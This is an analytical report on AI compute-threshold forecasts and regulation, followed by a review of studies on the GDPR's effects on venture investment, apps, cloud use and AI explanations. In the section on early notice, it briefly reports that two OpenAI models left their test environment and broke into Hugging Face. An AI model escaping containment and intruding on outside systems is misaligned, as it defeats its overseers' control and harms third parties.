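Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power used for AI. One analysis suggested that this total would grow 3.4-fold a year, while training compute had historically grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

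Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, such as the share of a year's training compute used by the largest model. They forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year as the largest models grow. Historically, models in each tenfold size range received about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. Each model was also about ten times as large, so every range contained roughly the same number of models. The median forecast is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest model grows fourfold a year, it moves 0.6 of a tenfold range further from the threshold, and the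 number of new models above the threshold rises by about 0.6 × 15 = 9 a year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run instead. It multiplied investment in hardware, computing power per dollar and the length of the run, and found that the computing power used in the largest run would grow about 4.6-fold a year. It then assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year and spread them over smaller sizes according to the pattern since 2010. Epoch AI originally assumed that the largest computing cluster would cost about $300 billion in 2030, but cut this to $200 billion because the implied electricity demand looked too high.

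The table gives the median forecasts for the end of each year, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's projections are for the start of the following year.

| End of | Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
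| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not stated |

The forecasts are close for the first two years, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both rely on Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI was also quite uncertain, forecasting about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

Kumar and Manning checked their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found their intervals contained every observed count. They considered this strong support for the method. I am more cautious, because they had fitted it to data that included those four years.

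### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later imply about 34 at that point. But Kumar and Manning already knew in April 2025 that the count was about 30, so the close match is limited evidence that they forecast well. The list is also uncertain, because only nine of its estimates are "high-precision" and ten are "speculative", and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold.

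Epoch AI's projection that ten models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2026 is harder to check, because eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical compute estimate. Only two have estimates above that level: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

Growth in the largest known training runs may have slowed. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3 in February 2025. If compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have stopped disclosing their largest runs. They may also have used the compute for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of it on experiments to find better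 training methods.

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which would provide an official count, but no such list appears to be public. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 model providers in August 2026. It did not name them all, and a provider that received a request does not necessarily have a model above the threshold.

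Even with full disclosure, an official count could differ from the forecasts because the two may not cover the same models. Epoch AI's projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. This restriction has little effect on the count near the frontier but lowers it substantially at smaller amounts of compute. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. Kumar and Manning also warned that their totals include models sold only outside the EU, and video models that the Act may not cover.

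Modified models cause another discrepancy. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projections, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But its list of 33 includes both GPT-4o and o1, although o1 may well build on GPT-4o. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines settled part of this question. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less than that.

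### What researchers expected compute to reveal

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that compute can serve as a first filter because more training compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm. They acknowledged that none of these relationships is exact, but expected any weakening to be gradual. They also thought thresholds would be hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

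Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, predicted that the existing thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data and training methods were making small models more capable, and that governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. In one of her examples, Llama-3 8B easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B.

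Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but it used only about five times as much compute, because Meta trained Llama on about four times as many tokens. Both models were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. The example shows that better methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but it is weak evidence about whether a threshold would miss the best models of its time.

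Although their conclusions differ, both papers accept that compute measures risk poorly and that thresholds need updating. They disagree mainly about how quickly the relationship between compute and risk would change, and whether regulators had a better starting point. Hooker proposed an index of several measures and a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in late 2024, replied to critics that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would waste effort on thousands of harmless ones and ruin many start-ups.

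### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. Inflection AI's Inflection-2 used 10^25 FLOP. The company said that its better successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is right, Inflection-2.5 fell below the EU's threshold, which the weaker Inflection-2 had reached.

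Such cases should become more common as methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A fixed threshold can still catch the first model with a new dangerous capability, but it will miss later models that reach it with less compute. Whether this is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose.

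Reasoning training widened the gap between compute and capability, because it can improve a model greatly without adding much compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released a few months later, were trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Apart from a small robotics model, the most compute-heavy fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of used 14% as much compute as pre-training. At that share, R1 would have used about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, that would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

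Models like o1 also use more compute to answer each question, which training thresholds don't count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it if users spend enough on running it. The paper also notes that many methods stop helping after a certain point. A model at the level of GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

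*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains why it would be hard to set a limit on the compute used to run models. Researchers know less about how this compute affects capability than about how training compute does, and the effect varies with the task and the model. Several organisations can also share the work without knowing about each other, so each may stay below the limit.

Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total is only about 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the much larger amount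 of compute used to train the teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the EU could still regulate such a student based on its benchmark results.

More compute did not reliably produce a better model above the compute threshold either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but according to Transformer, it was not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

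Hooker was right that small models would keep improving and that the compute used to run models would matter. Her broader prediction, that thresholds would fail to reduce risk, has not been tested. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that thresholds can serve as a first filter, has held up better. Epoch AI's list for mid-2025 includes the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably worked as a first filter for those companies. But the list cannot prove this, because Epoch AI often inferred a model's high compute from its strong performance.

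The case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were trained with 6.4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts both below it. A regulator that relied on that threshold alone in mid-2025 would have missed some of the most capable models available.

### How regulators have responded

Lawmakers have mostly kept the compute thresholds and changed the rules around them. California counts compute from later retraining towards its threshold, which Heim and Koessler had advised against. Huxiu reports that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly covers model development, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

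The EU has kept its threshold of 10^25 FLOP while studying alternatives. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* mentions six reports from the Commission's research centre with implications for how the Act regulates general-purpose models. Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues for measuring and updating the EU threshold, but notes that, like the current threshold, it covers only training compute. None of the threshold regimes Ansari compares imposes obligations based on the compute used to run a model after training.

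None of the laws in the table has adopted a threshold that moves with the largest model, which Kumar and Manning found would keep the number of new models above it roughly stable. With such a threshold, though, one company could change which of its competitors are regulated. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold had been a tenth of the largest training run, Grok-3 alone would have raised it from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and freed many competing developers from regulation.

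In the United States, the debate has returned to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold at that level. He said it was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models and could burden smaller developers.

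### Early notice and few firms

Supporters expected thresholds to give governments early warning, and the American executive order required companies to report planned training runs. But the first released model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. xAI may have had to report the model during training, while the order was still in force. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an otherwise sceptical essay, considered thresholds good enough for getting a few leading companies to talk to the government. The fairest test of the order may be whether it led to those conversations, which does not depend on how many models crossed the threshold.

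Outsiders cannot tell how many developers have met their duty under EU law to notify the Commission of models above the threshold, because there is no public list. The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

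A gap in the early warning became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A lower threshold would not have helped. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it is unclear whether the reporting duties applied. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act applies more broadly, with only narrow exceptions for AI systems that companies use internally.

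The prediction that thresholds would burden few firms has been more accurate. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, most of them large companies. Hooker expected the EU's threshold to affect "only a handful of models", which was too low, though not far from the number of developers. Neither of the 2025 forecasts covered the number of developers, which matters more for the total burden because one company can use the same testing procedures for several models.

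More firms could train models above the EU's threshold as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a model at the threshold cost about $7 million, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would have fallen to about $3.6 million by 2026, excluding staff and experiments. The regulator's workload would grow too. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 employees when enforcement began. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the threshold, or about two per employee.

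## How the GDPR changed investment, apps and firms' use of data

The AI Act's compute threshold is too new to show how companies adapt to a rule over several years. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and economists have published dozens of studies of how investors and companies responded to it. Most find that Europe lost some technology investment and that European companies used less data than they would have without it. The size of these effects is much less certain, and some of the most quoted figures are unreliable.

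### What people predicted

When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, it said that a single set of rules would save businesses around €2.3 billion a year. This figure appears in a law firm's summary, Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*. BEUC (2012), the European consumer organisation, gave it as an upper limit. It also said that the proposal would abolish a duty to notify authorities of data processing, which cost businesses about €130 million a year. Even if the €2.3 billion includes this amount, about 94% of the saving had to come from other sources, mainly companies no longer needing to follow different national laws.

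The €2.3 billion was a saving in administrative costs, all of which European Commission staff had recalculated after an internal review board commented on their draft. Administrative costs don't include lost investment, abandoned products or the data that companies stop collecting. Economists later tried to measure these effects.

The British government disagreed with the Commission. In November 2012 its Ministry of Justice published its own impact assessment and said that the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

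Critics' predictions about investment were vaguer. The think tank ITIF later wrote that many had expected the GDPR to make European technology firms less competitive, but it didn't say by how much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (2013) forecasts effects on trade but not on venture investment. In 2015 James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker made a more testable prediction. They argued from economic theory that privacy rules impose costs on all firms but hurt small and new ones most, partly because people consent more readily to companies they already know.

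### One estimate from 2018 to 2025

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in 24 EU countries with deals in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Their data came from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their investors. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of deals in the EU by 17.6% and the amount raised per deal by 39.6%. Their data covered only four months after the GDPR began to apply.

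The think tank ITIF combined the two figures and announced that venture investment in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". With 18% fewer deals, each 40% smaller, total funding would be 49% (0.82 × 0.60) of what it would otherwise have been.

This multiplication doesn't work because it treats the 39.6% as a fall in the average deal. Jia and colleagues calculated that figure from the logarithms of deal sizes, so halving a small deal counts as much as halving a large one. Suppose three start-ups would have raised $1 million, $1 million and $20 million, and the first two raise half as much. The fall calculated from logarithms is 37%, but total funding drops from $22 million to $21 million, less than 5%. Real venture deals are also very uneven in size. The average deal in the sample was about $22 million, while the median EU deal was $1.42 million.

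The working paper also estimates a 26.5% fall in total funding, about half of ITIF's figure. Even this is not quite the fall in Europe's total, because the estimate again uses logarithms and gives small countries as much weight as large ones.

ITIF put the loss at more than $4 billion a year. Jia and colleagues estimated a loss of $3.38 million per week for each country and industry category. Multiplying this by 52 weeks and 24 countries gives $4.2 billion, probably the source of ITIF's figure. But the study used two industry categories, so the total should have been $8.4 billion. It would have been four times as high if the researchers had not capped the largest weekly amounts. A few very large deals can therefore change the dollar estimate more than any plausible effect of the law.

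The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), covers a longer period, starting before the GDPR's adoption in 2016, and adds a comparison with the rest of the world. It found much smaller effects between adoption and May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, than afterward. Johnson's literature review, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), gives the 2021 paper's main result as a 26% fall in the number of deals.

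Estimates from the 2018 data alone had varied by more than the change from 17.6% to 26%. Leaving out May 2018, when Apple, Facebook and Google were already announcing new data rules for companies that use their platforms, raised the estimate to 22.8%. A different statistical model lowered it to 9.1%.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, examined which investors had pulled back. They added a second database and covered nearly 98,000 deals from 2014 to 2019. The number of European deals led by US investors fell by 20.6%, and the money invested in them fell by 13.2%. For deals led by European investors, the number fell by 13.0% and the money invested by 4.5%, with weaker statistical support. They compared the US-led deals with deals that Europeans led in the United States, so that estimate also depends on how European investors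 behaved there.

The pullback was strongest in the first ten months, when deals involving US investors fell by up to 26%. By the end of 2019 the drop had shrunk to about 15%. US investors also joined more rounds led by European investors, who presumably understood the new rules better.

In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a "triple difference", which adds a comparison between data-heavy industries and others. In an invented example, rounds with US but no EU investors fall from 100 to 72 in Europe's data-heavy industries and from 100 to 90 in its other industries, while nothing changes in the United States. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 28% for the data-heavy industries. The triple difference compares 72 with 90 and gives a fall of 20%, because the 10% decline in the other industries is assumed to come from something other than the GDPR, such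 as a weaker European economy.

Investment in the more exposed industries fell by 19.2% relative to the less exposed ones. The GDPR probably discouraged investment in the less exposed industries too, because almost every company handles some personal data. If so, the full effect on the more exposed industries was larger than 19.2%.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
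| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | July 2017 to September 2018 | EU and US deals | 17.6% fewer deals, 39.6% less per deal |
| ITIF's headline | Same | Same | More than 50% less investment |
| Journal version, 2021 | From before April 2016 | EU, US and rest of the world | 26% fewer deals |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | US-led deals in the EU and EU-led deals in the US | 20.6% fewer deals, 13.2% less money |
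| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | More and less exposed industries, in Europe and the US | 19.2% fewer rounds with US but no EU investors |

The five rows measure different things. The first and third cover all investors, while the last two cover only some, and the number of deals can fall without an equal fall in the money invested.

ITIF's figures also changed. In September 2025, ITIF (2025) reported a 13% reduction in investment by US investors. Three months later, ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) reported a 26% reduction in all venture investment since the GDPR. The 26% figure matches the journal version's fall in deals and is close to the 2018 estimate for funding, but both of those are short-run estimates. ITIF also cited a $1.21 trillion gap between European and American venture investment from 2015 to 2024, but the GDPR can explain only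 a small part of it because the gap was already large before 2018.

### Apps that disappeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of apps left Google's Play Store around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They compared the store before and after May 2018, without a comparison group, and also surveyed German app developers.

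Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reject the conclusion that the GDPR caused these changes. They rely on a critique by Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, who pointed out that Google had changed its review process and removed low-quality apps. Apple's App Store, which was subject to the same law, had no comparable wave of exits. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so most developers had little reason to withdraw an app worldwide because of a European law.

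The strongest objection is the comparison with Apple. If the GDPR had made a third of apps unprofitable, many should have left Apple's store too. The survey still suggests that the law put off some developers, and there is better evidence for a smaller effect. Johnson describes a British study by Pantelis Koutroumpis and colleagues, which compared industries that the data protection authority scrutinised closely with those it mostly left alone. In the closely watched industries, 12% fewer firms entered the market and 13% more left it, a difference that a clean-up of Google's store cannot explain.

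### Cloud storage and computing

Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's cloud service to compare its European and American business customers. In the GDPR's second year, European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power relative to American ones. The economists estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% tax on storing data.

The two reviews disagree about this study. Johnson treats it as good evidence that the GDPR achieved its aim of reducing data processing, but Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept it as evidence that the GDPR caused a slowdown.

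They note, first, that European companies' cloud use still grew, though more slowly than in the United States. If American storage had doubled, for example, a 26% gap would mean that European storage grew by 48%. American companies were also investing much more in AI, which needs a great deal of storage and computing. Private AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020, while it stagnated in Europe.

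The gap was widest in manufacturing, where storage was 40% lower, and much smaller among software and service companies. This is also odd, because manufacturers probably hold less personal data than software companies, so a privacy law should have affected them less.

The economists based their estimate that data became 20% more expensive on shifts in storage relative to computing. In Europe, storage fell by about 13% relative to computing (0.74 ÷ 0.85 = 0.87). This method works only if the GDPR raised the cost of storage more than the cost of computing. Martin and von Grafenstein see no reason to assume it did, because the law regulates both. They may be overlooking that the GDPR also limits how long companies may keep personal data, which affects storage in particular. But nobody knows how much more the law raised the cost of storage, so the 20% is at best a rough guess.

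### Websites and market concentration

Websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, many of which collect personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that European websites used about 15% fewer of these services just after May 2018, but that use had mostly returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. Another study covered third-party cookies, the small files that outside companies use to track visitors. The number on European news sites fell from about 87 per visit to 32 and later rose to 58.

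Two research teams independently found that when websites dropped suppliers, they tended to keep the large ones, which made the market more concentrated. This supports earlier warnings that privacy rules could weaken competition, though the mechanism differed from the one Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker had proposed. Johnson and his co-authors found no sign that people's consent choices caused the concentration, perhaps because websites rarely displayed their list of suppliers prominently.

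Foreign websites with few European visitors made deeper cuts than websites that mainly served Europeans. Johnson attributes this to the fines, which depend on a company's worldwide turnover. A site that earns little from Europeans risks almost as large a fine as one that depends on them, so it has more reason to be careful.

The GDPR also changed the data that researchers use to study it. Goldberg and colleagues found that recorded page views and online sales fell by about 12% on websites that used Adobe's analytics software. But the software cannot record visitors who refuse consent. The researchers tried to separate these missing visitors from lost business and concluded that actual page views and sales had fallen by at least about 0.5%, so the real loss could have been anywhere from trivial to serious.

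### Studies that found no harm, or a gain

In one of the few randomised experiments, Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid worked with a large European telecommunications company that had to ask its customers for consent again. Some customers got the request immediately and others later. The share agreeing to at least some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, and the company sold more to the customers it had asked. Because the order was random, a shock to the European economy cannot explain the result.

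But the experiment tested only a well-run consent request to the company's existing customers, not the whole GDPR. Fewer than 5% agreed to share their location or to let other companies use their data. A start-up that has no customers and needs to buy data would probably have done much worse.

Two other studies found no measurable effect, one on how much news websites published and the other on how internet networks connect with each other. Heli Koski and Nelli Valmari examined nearly 267,000 European and American firms and found no significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in data-intensive industries.

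Using German survey data, Knut Blind and colleagues found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but firms' sales from improvements to existing products rose by 1.8%, while sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9%. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that some of these improvements were just changes that made old products comply with the law. In the 2018 survey, 35% of firms said that data protection rules hampered innovation, and under 5% said they helped it.

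The GDPR also created demand for software that helps companies comply. Johnson reports that the number of privacy technology suppliers grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, to 368. American companies dominate this market, so much of the gain went to firms outside Europe.

### What the reviews accept

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find only modest effects, but concluded that the GDPR has had a significant negative effect on innovation. They based this conclusion mainly on the venture capital research, the shift away from new products and surveys of German companies. They did not rely on the app and cloud studies.

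The surveys by Bitkom, a trade association for the digital industry, have the most dramatic results. Each year since 2020, at least 56% of companies have said that the GDPR made an innovation project fail or kept them from starting one, compared with 14% in 2019. Such answers show that the problem is common, but not how valuable the projects were or whether they would have succeeded. Bitkom also wants lighter rules, so it is not a neutral source.

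Johnson agrees that most research finds harm to firms, especially small ones and those that rely on data, but calls the evidence on innovation mixed. He also warns that researchers measured the effects of the GDPR as companies and regulators applied it, which differed from the law as written. Most companies in one survey said they did not yet comply in May 2018, and regulators did not fine the online advertising industry until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement could have had larger effects.

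The hardest problem is that the GDPR applied to every EU country on the same day, so anything else that happened to Europe or the United States around then can be mistaken for its effect. Martin and von Grafenstein use the American AI boom to challenge the cloud study, but the boom is also a problem for the venture studies, because Jia and colleagues count AI companies among the data-related start-ups in their 2025 draft. A surge of investment in American AI companies would make Europe's data-related start-ups look as if they had lost investment, and the triple difference would not remove this error.

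However, European deals also fell relative to the rest of the world. The gap for US investors opened around May 2018 and then narrowed, whereas a growing AI boom should have widened it. The GDPR probably reduced venture investment, at least until the end of 2019. None of these venture studies covers later years, so it is unknown whether it still does.

Jia and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their estimates could be too high if investors had moved their money from Europe to the United States.

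### Verdicts

The Commission's estimate that companies would save €2.3 billion is hard to check because nobody measured how much they saved by following one law instead of many. They probably saved less than the Commission expected, since national regulators still differ in resources and strictness. By September 2022, Spain had issued 496 of the 1,279 publicly known fines, compared with 115 in Germany. For many companies, the new costs exceeded any saving. About 80% of German firms told Bitkom that the GDPR had increased their compliance burden.

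The prediction that small and new firms would suffer most has better support. In the 2025 draft, US-led deals fell by about 23% for start-ups that had never raised venture capital and by 16% where the investor had led an earlier round in the same company. Evidence from the 2018 working paper supports the prediction less clearly, because the largest fall in deals was among companies more than nine years old.

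| Prediction | Direction | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission: one set of rules saves about €2.3 billion a year | Unmeasured, but total compliance costs rose for many firms | Unmeasured |
| British government: burdens far outweigh benefits | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Critics: European technology firms become less competitive | Borne out for venture investment up to 2019 | No figure predicted |
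| Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker: small and new firms suffer most | Borne out by most studies | No figure predicted |
| Earlier warnings: privacy rules weaken competition | Borne out for website suppliers in 2018 | No figure predicted |

The first two predictions could also be considered out of date, because they were about the Commission's 2012 proposal, which legislators negotiated for four more years before adopting the GDPR. The British prediction is especially hard to test, because doing so requires estimating the value of better privacy as well as the costs.

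## How the GDPR affected the building and release of AI

The studies of investment, apps and cloud storage cover technology firms in general. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers and think tanks also predicted how the GDPR would affect machine learning. Some thought a right to an explanation would make deep learning illegal, others thought limits on data use would leave developers with too little training data, and one think tank thought foreign companies would keep AI products out of Europe. Deep learning stayed legal and developers continued to train on Europeans' data, but several products reached Europe months late.

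### A right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them, as a loan refusal does. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

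*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) concluded that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Goodman and Flaxman thought this could require "a complete overhaul" of widely used techniques. They argued that an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for example whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. This is easy for a linear model, which gives each input a single weight. In a deep neural network, each input passes through many layers, and they questioned whether the weights could be explained. But they called these "good problems to have" because they expected the difficulties to encourage research on transparent and fair algorithms.

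In January 2018, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, tweeted that the GDPR was "making deep learning illegal". Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) collected some of the replies. Thomas Dinsmore, who worked for the software company Cloudera, pointed out that a duty to explain decisions affects the systems that make them, but need not dictate how data scientists train models.

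The Center for Data Innovation, which later produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act, made a more moderate forecast. *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) predicted that companies would switch to models that were easier to explain but less accurate, and that human review would remove much of the saving that makes automation worthwhile.

Other researchers denied that the right existed. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works in general, not an explanation of a specific decision. A credit agency explains its system when it lists the kinds of data it uses, and explains a decision when it tells an applicant why she got her score. The words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only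 in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble, and legislators seemed to have left them out of the binding text on purpose.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the right was not "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 already provided it. Wachter acknowledged in a blog post, reprinted in KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018), that future court rulings could still create such a right.

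### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

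The CJEU's ruling widened the reach of Article 22. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, explains that credit agencies now have to comply with the article themselves when lenders rely heavily on their scores. Wachter and colleagues had expected the word "solely" to limit Article 22 to a narrow range of decisions, and a bank employee's approval of a loan might have seemed to take the decision outside it.

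The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled the dispute about explanations in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable him to "understand and challenge" the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but can keep the algorithm secret.

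The judges ruled that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. They said a complicated formula would not be enough, and they did not ask for readable network weights. Before the GDPR took effect, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed telling people how different data would have changed a decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000.

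A company can find such an explanation by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model until the result changes. This works for a deep network as well as for a linear model, because nobody has to interpret the weights. But if a higher income, a longer employment history or fewer credit cards would each have changed the result, the company can choose which to mention, and it may leave out the one the applicant would most want to contest.

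Companies that score people had to change how they document and communicate decisions more than how they train models. They need to be able to reconstruct which data affected a person's result. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Lenders can avoid Article 22 by giving an employee real influence over the outcome, but this costs money, as Wallace and Castro predicted.

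Most deep learning, such as translation programs and chatbots that help with homework, is unaffected because it doesn't make decisions like whether someone gets a loan. Goodman and Flaxman correctly predicted that people would have a right to an explanation, but the "complete overhaul" they considered possible did not happen. Nobody appears to have measured whether the duty to explain made credit scoring less accurate.

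### Personal data in model training

In May 2018 the law professor Lilian Edwards told Fortune (2018) that the GDPR conflicted with how companies used large datasets. The regulation requires them to collect data for a stated purpose, to use no more than they need and to delete it afterwards. Machine learning developers often keep everything because they don't yet know what will be useful. Edwards also pointed out that people cannot validly consent to a purpose that nobody has told them about.

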